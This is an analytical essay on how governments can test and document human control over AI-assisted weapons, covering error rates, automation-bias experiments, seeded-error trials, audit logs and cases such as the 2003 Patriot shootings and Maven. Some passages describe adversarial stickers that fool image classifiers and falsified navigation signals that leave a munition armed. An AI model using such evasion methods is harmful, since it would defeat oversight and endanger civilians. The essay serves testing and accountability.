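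The error rate per lorry can be much higher than the error rate per picture. If the software examines 30 pictures of a lorry as the munition flies past, and has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging it in each, it will flag about 3 per cent of lorries at least once. In practice the errors are not independent, because successive pictures share the same light and angle, so testers have to count passes over whole vehicles to find the true rate.

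### The same detector in two places

A manufacturer might advertise software that recognises 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles as armoured. A commander could send a munition with this software over a busy main road or a stretch of front line that most civilians have left.

| | Main road | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the area | 1,000 | 220 |
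| Armoured vehicles among them | 20 | 200 |
| Armoured vehicles nominated as targets | 19 | 190 |
| Other vehicles nominated as targets | About 20 | 0.4 |
| Share of nominations that are correct | 49% | 99.8% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 97.9% | 95.3% |

A press release would probably quote the last row. By that measure the software does better on the main road than over the front line, even though half of its nominations on the road are wrong. The example munition attacks the first vehicle it nominates. If it meets the vehicles in random order, about half of its attacks over the road would hit a vehicle that is not armoured, compared with about one in 475 over the front line.

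If a is the share of vehicles that are armoured, r is the share of armoured vehicles that the software recognises, and f is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, then the share of its nominations that are correct is ar / (ar + (1 − a)f). In this example, the commander affects a but not r or f.

For 19 out of 20 nominations to be correct on the main road, the manufacturer would have to cut the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. To support that claim, the ministry would then need about 3,000 passes over civilian vehicles without a false flag. A commander can get an even higher share of correct nominations from the existing software by choosing the front line instead. The choice of area and time is therefore part of the human control that the ministry has to prove. Its evidence file should contain the traffic estimate for each planned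 launch area in the trials and a count of the vehicles actually there.

A commander who launches at night to avoid traffic needs results from tests done at night, because the time of day can affect the software's performance as well as the traffic. Suppose the commander waits until 3 a.m., when only 98 other vehicles share the road with the 20 armoured ones. With the same error rates, about 91 per cent of nominations would be correct. But the munition might have to use an infrared camera in the dark. If it then recognised only 80 per cent of armoured vehicles and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, 62 per cent of nominations would be correct.

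### New surroundings and deliberate deception

Armed forces rarely publish figures on how much their software deteriorates outside test conditions. In December 2021, however, Defense One quoted Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force describing an experimental program trained to recognise a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked at several missiles from almost overhead, the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence stayed at about 90 per cent. This is one officer's anecdote, and it does not include the number of trials. But if the example munition's software behaved in the same way, its confidence threshold of 0.90 would offer little protection, because its scores would stay high even when a change in surroundings made it less accurate.

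Civilian researchers have measured the effect of a milder change more carefully. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test pictures for two standard collections, following the original methods as closely as they could and without trying to make the pictures harder. Existing classifiers were still less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points for one collection and 11 to 14 for the other.

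Deliberate deception can do far more damage. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier mistook it for a different sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 per cent of the frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had full access to the classifier when they designed the stickers. An enemy would usually lack that access, but might gain it by recovering an unexploded munition.

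These results are several years old and none of them concerns a weapon in service, so newer software may perform better. They justify asking for the munition's own figures but can't be used to estimate them. Britain has collected recordings suitable for testing. In a trial that Wired-Gov described in 2022, staff from the defence laboratory Dstl drove military vehicles among other vehicles and buildings while optical and infrared cameras recorded them against different terrain, with camouflage and obscurants. The ministry owns the recordings and planned to share them with developers for training and validation, but it would have to withhold some for independent tests.

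An enemy also makes the trial-count calculation less reliable. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent applies to conditions that arise by chance, but an opponent who finds one paint scheme that defeats the software can use it on every vehicle. A peer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) recalled a German general's saying that anybody with only two possible courses of action will always adopt the third. Testers should therefore list each trick they tried and its result, keep these results out of the overall error rate, and repeat the tests as the enemy adapts.

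### Comparison with weapons that people operate

People misidentify things too. In 2023 Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge, told the Lords committee about an algorithm that had mistaken a cat for a dog. A peer said they had recently mistaken a dog for a cat. "You didn't shoot it," Yusef replied, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*. She had a fair point that some errors do more harm than others. But soldiers do sometimes shoot at things they have misidentified, and her answer doesn't show whether software would do so more often.

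The committee wanted the comparison to include the fallibility of the people who operate existing weapons. The UK Government replied that its research would explore which tasks AI can do better than a person, but that its priority was to get the best out of people and machines working together. It would also consider the effects on workload, staffing and training. This approach is sensible for a headquarters program whose output an officer checks, but it suits the example munition less well, because nobody is working with the munition once an enemy has jammed the link.

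A fair comparison gives people and software the same task. Drone pilots could watch recordings from the munition's trial flights and mark the vehicles they would attack, with the same few seconds to decide. The Department of Defense recommends human baselines but cautions that relevant standards may not exist for every task. The choice of baseline can also determine the result, since the munition may do well against a tired pilot with a poor video link but badly against a scout with binoculars who can wait for a better view. If the army would otherwise have shelled the area, the ministry should compare expected civilian casualties, because counting misidentified lorries would miss most of the harm.

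Small samples make comparisons between the software's and the pilots' error rates unreliable. If the software misidentifies two lorries out of 400 and the pilots misidentify four, a ministry could announce that the software halves the error rate, even though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Pilots and software can have equal error rates but pose different risks. Pilots tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas every copy of a software version contains the same weights. If the software mistakes one model of bus for an armoured vehicle, a hundred munitions will share that fault. On the other hand, software does not get tired or frightened, and engineers who find the fault can correct every copy.

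### A one-page test summary

A ministry could fit the main results for the example munition on one page. This one covers version 4, which testers flew on 18 days in January at two ranges. All the figures are invented. The last column shows the true rates reasonably compatible with each result, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Test | Trials | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles, dry daylight | 1,200 passes | 6 wrongly flagged (0.5%) | 0.2–1.1% |
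| Civilian vehicles, light rain | 300 passes | 6 wrongly flagged (2%) | 0.7–4.3% |
| Civilian lorries fitted with anti-drone cages | 60 passes | 21 wrongly flagged (35%) | 23–48% |
| Armoured vehicles, dry daylight | 400 passes | 380 recognised (95%) | 92–97% |
| Disarming at the edge of the box or after 30 minutes | 300 flights | No failures | Failures below 1% (upper bound) |
| Disarming at the edge of the box, with false navigation signals | 40 flights | 3 still armed outside the box (7.5%) | 2–20% |
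| Human baseline: pilots watching the dry-daylight recordings | 1,200 passes | 12 wrongly flagged (1%) | 0.5–1.7% |
| Human baseline: pilots watching the recordings of caged lorries | 60 passes | 3 wrongly flagged (5%) | 1–14% |
| **Failures found** | | Takes caged lorries for armoured vehicles; can leave the box armed when an enemy falsifies its position | |
| **Not tested** | | Night, snow, fog, summer foliage, desert, towns, armoured ambulances | |

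The intervals treat every pass as independent, so the ministry would have to widen them if the results varied much from day to day.

A minister could truthfully quote an error rate of 0.5 per cent from this page, or 2.1 per cent by combining all 1,560 passes over civilian vehicles. The combined figure depends on how many caged lorries the testers happened to include. A commander needs the row that matches the planned area and an estimate of the traffic there.

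The software may be better than the pilots in dry daylight, but the two intervals overlap, so the trials do not establish this. The pilots are clearly better at recognising caged lorries. On this evidence, lawyers might approve the munition for dry daylight, in places with little civilian traffic and no caged lorries. They would have good reason to forbid it wherever an enemy can falsify navigation signals, at least until engineers correct that fault and testers repeat the flights.

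A summary that listed no failures would be less reassuring than this one. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* says that if testers find no negative evidence, "we probably haven't looked hard enough". The list of untested conditions is just as useful to a legislator. As long as armoured ambulances are on it, the ministry has no measurements to support a claim that the munition would not strike one.

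## Trials of the people who operate and supervise the weapon

In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Military Times reports that she argued the person who makes the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge what the software recommends.

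To show that its operators would exercise judgement, a ministry has to give them wrong recommendations and count how many they reject. The commission opened the hearing with an example of such judgement. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software trained to find weapons could reasonably have flagged the car, and an officer who saw only the software's output might well have approved the target.

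### Experiments on following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should lead a person to reject it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn looked for it in a simple military task given to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Britain, the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a short list of distinguishing features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

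In most rounds, an adviser then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training. They randomly chose whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted chance of a change was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge become overconfident about what AI can do.

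These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates. Participants also identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. Somebody who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so following the machine was not always a sign of bias.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested people closer to the job. In May 2025 it gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. It measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see that the AI was wrong. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, it estimated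 that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

The researchers call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result is encouraging, though the cadets still switched to the wrong answer about once for every 12 pieces of bad advice. The reason for their advantage over the civilians is uncertain. The cadets had scored 77 per cent in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the civilians did. The statistical model adjusts for some of these differences, but the researchers accept that they cannot prove that military training caused the cadets' advantage. The cadets were also volunteers, and 45 per cent of those invited took part.

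Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whereas the description made little difference to civilians. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but a crew told only that their software has "passed extensive tests" may likewise question it less. Operators of the example munition therefore need to see the same page of results as legislators, including the row on caged lorries.

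### From a survey screen to a crew under fire

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to assume such personnel differed from the public. The later result with cadets weakens that defence. Trials with civilians at a screen can show that automation bias exists and that it varies with how people understand the machine, but they cannot measure the error rate of a trained crew.

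That rate could be lower for a crew, who know their equipment and may have radar tracks and intelligence reports to check against the screen. It could also be higher, because a crew may be ten hours into a shift and under fire, with a superior waiting for an answer, while the cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing sergeants, other services and mid-career officers.

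In real operations, air-defence crews have both relied on automated systems that were wrong and rejected output that was correct. In 2003 failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. These cases don't show how often either mistake happens, but they suggest that stress can lead people to reject a machine's output as well as to accept it.

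Both experiments also differ from real work with the example munition. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer at a headquarters may see the software's recommendation first and have no earlier answer to defend. The experiments tested whether people would act on bad advice. An operator watching the munition's camera has nine seconds to decide, about as long as the participants had, but the munition attacks unless the operator aborts. The operator's mistake would therefore be to do nothing, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure such mistakes. Because of these differences, a ministry would have to run its own trial.

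### The seeded-error trial

In a seeded-error trial, testers hide known wrong recommendations among correct ones and count how many the operators reject. For the example munition, it could run like this:

1. Testers collect the errors, starting with the weapon's own failures, such as the 21 caged lorries from the January flights. They add cases in which the software recognises the vehicle correctly but an attack would be unlawful, such as a tank whose crew has put out a white flag. People outside the project agree on the right answer to each case.
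2. The ministry writes down the result it would regard as a failure.
3. Testers mix the errors with correct recommendations, in an order that the operators cannot predict.
4. Operators from the units that will use the munition work through them at real speed, during a full shift, with the usual radio traffic and other screens. They do not know how many errors there are.
5. A computer records each decision, how long it took and which information the operator opened.
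6. The same operators judge similar pictures without any recommendation. If they miss just as many caged lorries unaided, the pictures are hard and automation bias is not the cause.

All of this takes place on a simulator or with recorded flights, because a planted error that reached a live weapon could kill somebody.

For example, if ten operators see 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and reject 150 of the wrong ones, their catch rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 69 to 81 per cent. If the software later makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and the operators catch errors at the same rate as in the trial, they would miss about 12 or 13. The ends of the interval give a range of about 10 to 16 missed errors.

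The average can hide a weak operator. If each of the ten operators saw 20 errors, nine might have caught 16 each and the tenth only six, which still adds up to 150. The average can also hide a weakness shared by the whole group, who might have caught 98 of 100 obvious errors but only 52 of 100 subtle ones. The ministry should therefore report results for each operator, without names, and for each type of error. Decisions by the same person also tend to resemble one another, and even a modest resemblance would widen the interval to about 65 to 85 per cent.

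It is hard for testers to decide how many errors to plant. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency medical decisions, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The aim was to include enough errors to detect over-reliance, but not so many that people would stop trusting the system. It put the errors in borderline cases to make them look realistic.

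Even that proportion may overstate how well the operators perform. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who sees a mistake in every fifth recommendation stays alert, but may stop checking if only one in 200 is wrong. More accurate software can therefore make supervision worse. If engineers cut the errors from 50 to 20 in every 1,000 recommendations, but the operators' catch rate fell from 75 to 40 per cent, 12 errors would still pass, about as many as before.

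Testers need 4,000 recommendations to plant 200 errors at a rate of one in 20, and 40,000 at a rate of one in 200. They could spread these over months of ordinary training. Airports do something similar by adding false images of weapons to the X-ray scans of bags that staff are checking.

Operators will be unable to catch some errors. Kahn and colleagues left out the rounds in which a hidden feature prevented participants from checking the advice. That was right for measuring bias, but a ministry should keep such cases and report them separately, because even a vigilant operator cannot see a white flag outside the camera's view. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of proposals to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that opaque and brittle software is a design problem, not an operator problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely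 fixed once a system is in service. If operators miss half the caged lorries because the picture is too small, the ministry should change the display before it blames them. The change will be cheaper if the ministry runs the trial before it signs the main contract.

### Why approval rates prove nothing

Operators who reject every recommendation would catch every wrong one, so testers also have to count the correct recommendations that operators reject. These rejections can do harm, because an enemy rocket launcher that an officer wrongly leaves alone may fire on a town an hour later.

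People sometimes reject good advice for worse judgements of their own. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment on people's concern for how they appear, participants knew that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. Some still replaced its recommendations with their own answers, which were right only about 25 per cent of the time. Officers might do the same if their superiors praised them for overruling the software. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but the researchers counted any failure to switch answers as a rejection. They concede that some people may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it, so the figure is weak evidence of distrust.

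In the next table, an attentive crew and an inattentive one see the same 1,000 recommendations. The inattentive crew ignores the pictures and rejects 23 per cent of the recommendations at random.

| | Attentive crew | Inattentive crew |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 200 | 150 (75%) | 46 (23%) |
| Correct recommendations rejected, out of 800 | 80 (10%) | 184 (23%) |
| Recommendations approved, out of 1,000 | 770 (77%) | 770 (77%) |
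| Catch rate minus rate of wrongful rejection | 65 points | 0 points |

A minister could truthfully tell Parliament that either crew had rejected nearly a quarter of the software's recommendations. The last row distinguishes the crews, because a crew that cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones rejects both at the same rate, however strict or lenient it is.

A high approval rate doesn't show that a crew is checking the weapon's recommendations. If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, a perfect crew approves 95 per cent of them, and so does a crew that rejects every twentieth one without looking. During real operations, a ministry usually knows only the approval rate, because nobody has yet established which recommendations were wrong. In a seeded-error trial, the testers know which recommendations are wrong because they planted the errors, so they can measure how many the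 crew catches.

Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer, proposed to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee measuring how often people err "in either direction" in a simulator, then comparing their error rates with the machine's (*Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023, transcript). He argued that if the machine made fewer errors of both kinds, it would be unethical not to delegate authority to it.

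His measurements are the right ones, but they should also cover people and software working together. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the software alone would make 50 wrong attacks. With the attentive crew supervising, about 12 or 13 of those would go ahead, but the crew would also reject 95 sound targets. That trade-off would be bad for a ship under missile attack and probably good for a munition used against vehicles near a town. The software would also have to do well on the white flags and ambulances, which a comparison limited to recognising vehicles would leave out.

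### Time for each decision

A catch rate measured with 15 minutes for each decision would not apply to a headquarters where officers have 20 seconds. The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, raised the question of decision time on its first day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the campaign had struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to the transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says this was ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, the software that helped with the targeting.

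A thousand targets in a day means one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working in parallel would each have had about 14 minutes per target, and 50 teams would have had 72 minutes. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could turn processes that used to take hours or days into seconds. His assurance is compatible with the calculation, but neither establishes how much thought went into a decision.

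Ten teams is only a guess. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Twenty people split across two 12-hour shifts would put ten on duty at a time. At the pace of that first day in Iran, each target would get 14 minutes of one person's time, with nobody to check the result. But Caine was describing a much larger operation, which may have been staffed quite differently. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, which makes Maven, declined to comment on the system's performance.

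The figure of 86 seconds may describe how fast the forces attacked rather than how long people took to decide, because analysts could have vetted many of the targets beforehand. Caine said that months, and in some cases years, of planning had gone into this set of targets, and he mentioned strikes on hundreds of pre-planned ones. If analysts had already vetted 800 of the 1,000, only 200 would have needed a fresh decision that day, or one roughly every seven minutes. Ten teams sharing that work would have had 72 minutes for each new target. A vetted target still needs a last check, because a building's use can change after an analyst lists it. Whether that happened is one of the questions about the school in Minab that a missile struck on the first day.

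The slower days after the first may deserve more attention, because a growing share of targets is likely to be new as a force works through its prepared list. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), from the command that ran the campaign, gives more than 11,000 targets in 29 days, or about 380 a day. If all 380 were new, ten teams would have 38 minutes for each, about half the time they had for each new target on the first day under the earlier assumption.

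The software can also produce candidate targets much faster than forces have struck them. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. The higher rate is one target every 17 seconds around the clock. She also said that the ability to cross-check was eroding. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate, or one every 50 seconds.

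Kahn and colleagues think the reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to assess Lavender's targets were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a trial that tested only the officers would miss part of the problem. An officer who follows an order to approve every target above a certain score is not showing automation bias, so the evidence file should contain the order as well as the officer's results.

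A ministry could settle most of these questions for a past operation with a few records:

- when each target first entered the list, and whether a person or the software proposed it;
- when somebody last checked what the target was being used for;
- how long the approving officer had it on the screen;
- how many people with authority to approve were on duty, and what else they were doing;
- how many proposed targets they rejected.

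The ministry should report the spread of decision times as well as the average. An average of 14.4 minutes over 1,000 targets could come from 900 decisions that took 20 seconds each and 100 that took 2 hours and 21 minutes each. These figures would not reveal where a target was, so a ministry could probably publish them once the operation had ended.

Testers could then repeat the seeded-error trial at the speeds in the records. If operators caught 75 per cent of errors when they had 14 minutes and 30 per cent when they had 20 seconds, commanders would have grounds to set a minimum review time. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a "temporal minimum", with a mission-specific exception for fully autonomous attacks. A minimum is easy to audit, but an officer can spend that time looking at a picture that contains too little information, so it should come with a measured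 catch rate.

### Training and licensing operators

The Lords committee recommended that operators receive enough training to have the "confidence and capacity" to override the system. The UK Government agreed in 2024, adding that operators would not need an engineer's technical knowledge. It also repeated two commitments from its 2022 AI strategy: the ministry would explore options for a distinct skill set or trade of "AI-enabled military operator", and it would introduce auditable licensing and routine re-certification for these operators "where appropriate". It agreed that training and licensing should cover law and ethics as well as technical skills.

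The ministry could keep the first commitment by exploring the options and rejecting them all. The second is firmer, apart from the words "where appropriate". Legislators can check whether the ministry has kept it by asking when the first licence was issued, how many people hold one, how many failed, and which systems require one.

Other governments have made similar promises. Kahn and colleagues report that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. At the Lantos hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for more AI education across the armed forces and specialised training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems.

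It is less clear what the training should contain. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine accidents with cars, airliners and air-defence systems, and recommend tackling the bias through training, design and organisational processes together. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers, which suggests that a short introductory course might even do harm. But in the study with cadets, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. A ministry can test its own course by running a seeded-error trial before and after it, with new errors each time. If the catch rate rose from 75 to 80 per cent on another 200 errors, chance could easily explain the difference, but it would be an unlikely explanation for a rise to 85 per cent. The rate of wrongful rejections would also have to stay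 about the same, or the course might only have taught people to reject advice more often.

An operator's licence for the example munition should name the software version. An operator who has learned that version 4 mistakes caged lorries for tanks may not know what version 5 gets wrong, so operators should be re-certified when a new version changes the pattern of errors. The practical test should also include pressure from a superior. In some rounds, an officer playing the commander could press the operator to approve a wrong target, and the examiners would record whether the operator refused.

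Commanders need a licence too, because if an enemy jams the link, the commander's decision to launch is the last one a person makes. Testers can plant errors in launch plans as they do in recommendations. They might give a commander 40 plans, ten of which contain a fault, such as a box over a town where nobody has tested the weapon, or four-hour-old pictures of the roads described as current. A commander who refused eight of the ten faulty plans would have a catch rate of 80 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 44 to 97 per cent. That interval is too wide to show much about one person, so the ministry would have to pool the results of many commanders before telling Parliament how well they judge launches.

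## Records and investigations from actual use

Even the best trials of commanders and crews take place under conditions that testers arranged, so a ministry also needs records of real attacks. These records are harder to interpret because investigators have to find out what each target was. In a trial, the testers already know which vehicle was a lorry because they put it there.

### What a system has to log

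Suppose the example munition destroys a lorry fitted with an anti-drone cage. The fault could lie with the software, the operator, the commander's choice of area or the intelligence behind that choice. An investigator would need these records to find out:

- the software version, with the hash of its weights and the recognition threshold, to check that the munition carried what the lawyers had approved;
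- the limits that the commander set before launch, and the intelligence the commander had seen, with its age;
- the camera pictures and navigation data, with the software's score for every object it considered, including those it passed over;
- what the operator's screen showed, since the radio link may have delayed or blurred the picture;
- the time of each event, from one synchronised clock;
- every abort order, dismissed warning and changed setting, with the name of the person responsible;
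- the assessed result, meaning what the munition hit, whom it harmed and how anybody knows.

If the weights were frozen, engineers can load the same version and rerun it on the stored pictures. They should get the same scores, whereas a pilot who misidentified a lorry can only try to remember what he saw. The scores show how the software classified the pictures, but not necessarily why. According to Military Times, Joseph Chapa told the Lantos hearing that some AI systems may be difficult to audit after the fact.

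The warhead destroys the munition's camera and memory along with the target. While the link works, the ground station can save everything the operator receives, and half an hour of video at two megabits a second is only about 450 megabytes. If an enemy jams the link, the ministry still has the launch settings but loses the pictures the software used to choose its target. The ministry therefore has the least evidence about the attacks that no operator could stop. The makers could program the munition to send one still picture and its score in a short burst before impact, or a second drone could film the result. Neither would always work, so the ministry should report how many attacks left no picture.

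Investigators also have to know that nobody edited the log afterwards. A program can add to each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an entry breaks the match with the next. Somebody could still rewrite the whole log without being detected, unless the ministry sends the latest hash to a person outside the unit every day. The hash reveals nothing about the attack, so the ministry could do this even for a secret weapon.

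Soldiers may resent having every decision recorded, particularly if a prosecutor might read the log, but good records can clear a crew as well as incriminate it.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, describes a series of failures. Patriot's computer misclassified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for identifying such missiles covered the many available worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have.

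The battery then sent the aircraft an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the Tornado's crew did not know about. Nobody had loaded the battery with the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a limited picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

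The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry could trace the accident to the criteria, the rules, the training and the missing equipment because it had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from both countries.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report on how the Army had handled the human side of the system. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had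 atrophied. An American F-16 pilot also made the opposite mistake and fired on a Patriot battery, though nobody died, according to the U.S. Army.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board also wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". Even the time available to the crew that shot down the Tornado is unclear. Hawley puts it at under 10 seconds, and the British inquiry at about a minute. The two may have measured different things, but anybody judging whether the crew had a real chance to refuse needs to know which figure applies.

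Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had indicated that Patriot's software could misclassify the objects it tracked. The developers did not fully correct the fault, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's mistakes, but no test checked whether they could, as a seeded-error trial would have done. The query system had also performed poorly in many exercises, according to the Defense Science Board.

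Hawley attributes the shootings partly to automation bias, but traces the bias to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He quotes the Army's own inquiry, which called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct the problems. Simulated friendly-fire shootings, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent, yet the request to release the software mostly left out the problems with crews and training. After an inquiry, legislators should therefore ask for the results of the next test as well as the list of recommendations.

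Parliament may have to wait for an inquiry's findings. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, placed the Tornado summary in the House of Commons Library nearly 14 months after the shooting. An inquiry into a friendly-fire attack on a Royal Marine landing craft finished in December 2003, but the ministry did not publish the report until February 2006, according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. A weapon with monthly software updates would have received about 26 of them between those two dates.

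### Totals and their denominators

Patriot's record can look alarming or reassuring, depending on whether its errors are measured against engagements or flights. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were wrong. The Defense Science Board counts 41,000 coalition flights, or one shooting of a friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights.

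Both figures are correct. A pilot would want the risk per flight, but legislators who want to know how well people controlled the weapon should look at the engagements, because those are the occasions on which somebody fired. With only 11 engagements, the 95 per cent interval for the share that were errors is wide, from about 2 to 52 per cent. As with the example munition over a busy main road, a rare error made up a large share of the firings because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

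The example munition needs the same care. Suppose units launch it 400 times in a year. It finds no target on 76 flights, operators abort 24 attacks, and the other 300 go ahead.

| Count | Share of all 400 launches | Share of the relevant cases |
|---|---|---|
| 24 attacks aborted | 6% | 10% of the 240 nominations made while the link was working |
| 15 warnings from the planning software overridden | 4% | 30% of the 50 launches that triggered a warning |
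| 6 wrongful engagements | 1.5% | 4% of the 150 attacks that somebody assessed |

The number of launches needs a comparison too, with the number that units requested, because it leaves out any that commanders refused.

A rise in aborted attacks could mean that the software has got worse or that operators have become more attentive. Reviewers can tell which by re-examining the stored images from the aborted attacks and from a random sample of those that went ahead.

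In the last row, only 150 of the 300 attacks were assessed, and six of those were wrongful. If all the unassessed attacks hit lawful targets, the true error rate is 2 per cent. If they were as accurate as the assessed ones, there were 12 wrongful engagements and the rate is 4 per cent. They may well have been less accurate, because the attacks that are hardest to assess include those made with a jammed link, when no operator could correct the software. A ministry that reports six wrongful engagements should therefore also report that 150 attacks were not assessed.

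Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked at the Lantos hearing to what extent the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, according to Military Times. He wanted post-operation reviews to establish whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets and whether their errors had contributed to civilian deaths.

### Lavender, Minab and Zaporizhzhia

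Three recent cases show how little outsiders can establish without such records. In April 2024 journalists, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Lavender system had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Cole and Wilkinson write that human rights organisations and a United Nations commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, partly through its reported use of the system, and that Israel denies the allegations. The Israeli military said in 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack.

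If Lavender was only a reference tool, as the military says, the records should show analysts reaching a conclusion about each target from other sources and rejecting a fair number of names. If officers mostly approved what the software proposed, as the journalists reported, the records should show brief checks and few rejections. Nobody has published such records, so the dispute rests on anonymous testimony and an official denial.

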